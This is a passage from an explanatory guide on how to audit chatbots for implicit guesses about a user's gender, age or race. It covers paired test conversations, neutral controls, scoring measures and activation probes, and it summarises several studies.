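4. Run every version in new chats on accounts with the same settings, with memory and custom instructions off. Alternate the versions, so that an update to the chatbot affects all of them.
5. Collect many replies to each version.
6. Compare the replies using a measure chosen in advance, and hide from the person or program doing the scoring which version produced which reply.
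7. Repeat the test with other letters and other cues.

Suppose the chatbot advises explaining the career break in 70 of 100 replies to the netball version, 50 of 100 to the rugby version and 52 of 100 to the neutral swimming version. The gap between netball and rugby is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. Comparing each with swimming suggests that netball raises the rate and rugby hardly affects it. Without the swimming version, the auditor couldn't tell whether the netball player was getting extra advice or the rugby player was missing some.

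One reply per version would have been nearly useless. At these rates, a single pair of replies would agree half the time, and in 15% of pairs only the rugby player would get the advice. Reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 700 replies per version, but the result would apply only to that letter. An auditor studying cover letters in general would learn more from 50 letters with 14 replies each.

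In longer chats, once the chatbot's first replies differ, the user's next message may no longer fit both versions of the chat. An auditor with direct access to a model can insert the same prewritten replies into every version. In an ordinary app, it is simpler to put the cue and the question in a single message.

### Cues that carry a topic with them

Even a clear difference between the netball and rugby versions doesn't prove that the chatbot guessed a gender, because the auditor has changed the sport as well as the hint about gender. The model may associate the two sports with different kinds of job or personality.

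Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, met the same difficulty with a much larger set of paired chats. They had GPT-4o write matched conversations for 50 scenarios. Each conversation had five user messages, and each message contained either a cue to race, gender or age, such as a mention of playground games, or a neutral substitute. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. Across five open models and nine kinds of cue, the recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of 45 combinations. Cues suggesting that the user was a child changed the recommendations in every model.

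A model that recommends children's films after a chat about playground games may have guessed that the user is a child, or it may just be continuing the subject, as it would for a parent or teacher. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't claim that the models inferred anyone's identity before answering.

The test is more informative when it uses several unrelated cues. If a mention of netball, a first name and a remark about clothes all change the advice in the same direction as "I'm a woman", the chatbot is more likely to be guessing the user's gender than making three separate associations. If mentioning netball changes the advice but "I'm a woman" doesn't, the chatbot is more likely to be responding to the sport itself, although developers may also have trained it to be more careful when users state their gender.

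Different cues to the same trait often change a chatbot's answers in different ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, asking for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or an outright statement. They measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue, then correlated these changes between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern.

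Different lists of names for the same race gave a correlation of about 0.99, but dialect and the other cues gave about 0.49. On average, signalling the same race in different ways produced a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.98 for signalling different races in the same way. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. The paper reports similar patterns for gender.

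The 0.98 may partly reflect the format of the cues. Putting any name or old conversation before a question can change the answer, whatever race it suggests, and that change would appear in both groups. Comparing each cue with a neutral one in the same format would remove this shared effect. An auditor who has tested only names should still draw conclusions only about names.

Neutral chats also show what result a measuring tool gives when there is nothing to find. Neplenbroek and colleagues generated 14,000 scripted chats for their 2025 study, including neutral ones in which the user mentioned items such as bread and water instead of stereotyped items. They used probes to track the model's apparent assumption about the user over six messages.

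By the end of the chats, the probe for one model, Gemma 2, classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items and 7.4% of the neutral ones. For age, however, the probes for two of the three models drifted towards "child" even in neutral chats. Without the neutral chats for comparison, a researcher testing childish topics could have mistaken this drift for a guess based on those topics.

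### Measuring how far answers moved

Free text can differ in many ways, so the result depends on what the auditor measures. Yan and colleagues used two measures. The first was how similar the plots of the recommended films were, calculated by software that turns text into numbers. The second was the share of the five films that GPT-4o associated with the group in question. A human agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 80% of the time. If a chatbot replaces one thriller with another, only the first measure changes. If the number of children's films rises from one in five to three in five, the second rises by 40 percentage points.

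*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to handle random variation. Researchers at OpenAI replayed users' first messages to ChatGPT under different first names. The name was in the memory or the custom instructions, so the message itself stayed the same. One message asked for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering.

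If ChatGPT read "ECE" as education half the time and engineering half the time, regardless of the user's name, a quarter of all pairs would give the woman education and the man engineering by chance. Another quarter would do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which leaves zero when the name has no effect. They also found that ChatGPT's answers varied with the name when the request was for "5" ECE projects but not when it was for "some", so an auditor should test several wordings of each question as well as several cues.

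GPT-4o judged the pairs. When the researchers labeled which answer had gone to a woman and which to a man, it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the labels. Hiding the labels reduced this problem, and the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was then below 0.1% on random chats, although it exceeded 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier, and they count only differences that GPT-4o classified as harmful.

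Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, show how an outsider can run such a test in the ordinary ChatGPT app, and what can go wrong. They opened three new accounts and created Republican, Democratic and neutral personas. The political personas expressed views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes without naming a party. The researchers put each persona's views in the custom instructions and, separately, in saved memories. They then asked eight questions in new chats, such as how to improve the world. An auditor could replace the political views with cues to age or gender.

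The hardest part was getting ChatGPT to store the views in its memory. It stored nothing when the researchers repeated them ten times, so they discussed each view with it until it stored something. This also failed for two of the Republican views, so they told ChatGPT to remember them. The two accounts' memories therefore differed in length and detail as well as politics. Custom instructions are easier to match across accounts because the auditor writes every word.

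The answers to some questions did differ in ways that fit the personas. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT recommended securing borders to the Republican persona with custom instructions, although the persona had never mentioned immigration. It recommended renewable energy to the Democratic one. This is the study's best evidence that ChatGPT inferred a broader political outlook rather than just repeating what the user said.

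The numerical comparison is much less convincing. It used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The Republican persona's answers with memory had an average similarity of 0.24 to the Democratic persona's and 0.23 to those of the same Republican persona with custom instructions. On this measure, the answers of opposing personas were no further apart than those of two versions of the same persona.

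Most questions also got just one reply per condition. The two questions about recent events were asked again on another day, and when the question was about news stories, the same persona mostly received different items. Asking each question 20 times per condition would show how much the replies vary when nothing has changed. Every difference between personas needs to be compared with that variation.

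### When the answers stay the same

If the netball and rugby versions lead to the same advice, the chatbot may have missed the cue, it may have guessed a gender without using the guess, or gender may be irrelevant to the question. The neutral swimming version doesn't show which explanation is right. A chatbot that assumes every user is a man until it sees evidence to the contrary will give the same answer to the rugby and swimming versions, even though it has guessed a gender in both.

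In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) separated some of these possibilities in eight models that accept speech. They tested each model with either a recording or a transcript, and with or without a written label for the speaker's age or gender. In one task, the model received a recording of a synthetic voice and chose between a continuation that matched a stereotype and one that contradicted it. A model that chooses the stereotype half the time counts as balanced. The table gives four models' results for elderly speakers.

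| Model | Elderly voices it recognised when asked | Stereotyped choices, voice only | Stereotyped choices, voice plus written age |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| AF-3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral looked almost equally fair when given only the voice, although only Qwen3-Omni could usually recognise an elderly speaker. Both made strongly stereotyped choices when they were also given the speaker's age in writing. Voxtral's balanced choices may therefore reflect a failure to recognise age, and might disappear if it became better at doing so. AF-3 recognised no elderly voices, but its choices stayed close to balanced even when it was given the age in writing.

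A default answer can also look like an inference about gender. In a health task, the models had to pick the answer that suited the speaker's gender, and they were right for 82.6% of female speakers on average but only 31.9% of male speakers. When the transcripts gave no hint of gender, the models still chose the female answer 77.9% of the time, so most of their success with women came from a default.

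A test of a text chatbot can use this design. If neither the cue nor an outright statement of the user's gender changes the advice, the answer to that question probably doesn't depend on gender, and the auditor should try another question. If only the statement changes the advice, the chatbot either missed the cue or made a guess that it didn't use. Asking the chatbot to guess the user's gender in a separate copy of the chat can help distinguish these cases, but if it refuses, the auditor still can't tell which one occurred.

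### Reading the model's internal state

If a model's files are public, researchers can look for a guess before it appears in an answer. A probe multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is female. Researchers train the probe by finding weights that predict gender well on conversations where the user's gender is known.

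Chen and colleagues built their display on such probes. They lacked suitable real chats, so they had language models write conversations in which the user was, for example, a woman or a teenager. After each conversation they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and read the activations at that point. The probes were right about gender in 94% of conversations held back from training, and about age in 98%.

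Ending the chat with that phrase practically prompts the model to guess. Without the phrase, other probes that read the activations at the end of the user's own last message still reached 91% for gender and 96% for age. But the invented conversations may have been full of stereotypes, because a language model wrote them to reflect the user's gender.

Probes do much worse on real chats than on invented ones. In the 2026 topic study, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on conversations by people who had reported their characteristics. When choosing between two equally common groups, the best probes reached an F1 score of about 70 out of 100, averaged equally across groups. Guessing would give about 50. Those probes predicted proficiency in English, and probes for gender and age scored lower. The studies used different models and measures, but a probe's success on invented chats is a poor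 guide to its success on real ones.

A probe can read information that the model may not use in its answer. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Chen and colleagues asked a chatbot 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each, one with the model's activations pushed towards "male" and one with them pushed towards "female". GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended genders for 93% of the questions. In a similar test, pushing the activations towards low socioeconomic status changed an answer from suggesting direct flights to Hawaii to stating that none existed. These directions in the activations can therefore affect the model's answers. However, the researchers pushed hard, and an ordinary chat may never move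 the activations that far.

Yan and colleagues instead removed a signal that was already present. They calculated the difference in activations between cued and neutral chats, then subtracted it while the model chose films. In one model, Mistral, removing the gender signal reduced the share of films associated with a gender by 17 percentage points and left the share associated with a race almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the signal affected the recommendations. But the result was among the best of 18, only seven of which showed a significant reduction. The signal may also have represented the topics of the cues rather than the user's gender.

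Outsiders can't do any of this with ChatGPT or other closed chatbots, but probing Llama can suggest which cues are worth a paired test in those chatbots.

### What self-reports still add

A paired-conversation test measures the effect of a cue without showing how often real users supply it. Participants who donate their chats and report their gender can fill this gap. As a rough guide, a cue's contribution to the overall difference between women and men is

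effect of the cue × (share of women's chats with it − share of men's chats with it)

In the cover-letter example, mentioning netball instead of swimming raised the rate of advice by 18 percentage points. If 6% of women's letters and 1% of men's mention netball, the cue adds 0.9 points to the gap in advice rates between women and men. A cue with a large effect in the laboratory can therefore matter less in practice than a weak cue that appears in most women's chats.

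Real chats can also supply better cues than an auditor's own stereotypes. In PRISM, women talked more often than men about recipes, travel and planning celebrations, and men talked more often about AI, sport, music and television. Older users were more likely to raise climate change and elections. These patterns may not hold for everyday use, because nearly 4,900 of the conversations followed instructions to discuss values or a controversial topic, and all the participants came from Prolific. An auditor should check any cue against the chat histories of people who use the chatbot being audited.

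Self-reports also show which users a cue misclassifies. If 60 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men mention netball, one in seven of the people who mention it is a man, and a chatbot that treated netball as a "female" cue would get his gender wrong. It would also have no such cue for the other 940 women. Telling the chatbot one's gender may not prevent such errors. In the 2025 scripted chats, users stated their gender and then discussed things associated with another one, and Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

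Chen and colleagues' display let researchers compare the chatbot's implicit guesses directly with self-reports. Nineteen people used the chatbot to choose an outfit, plan a trip and design an exercise routine, and the researchers compared the display with the age, gender and education each person had reported. After six messages, the display was right 78% of the time. Averaged over the whole chat, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With eight men and 11 women, that gap could easily be due to chance.

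The participants' experiences still suggest what a larger study should look for. One man who had never stated his gender received suggestions for dresses while the display read "female". One woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male.
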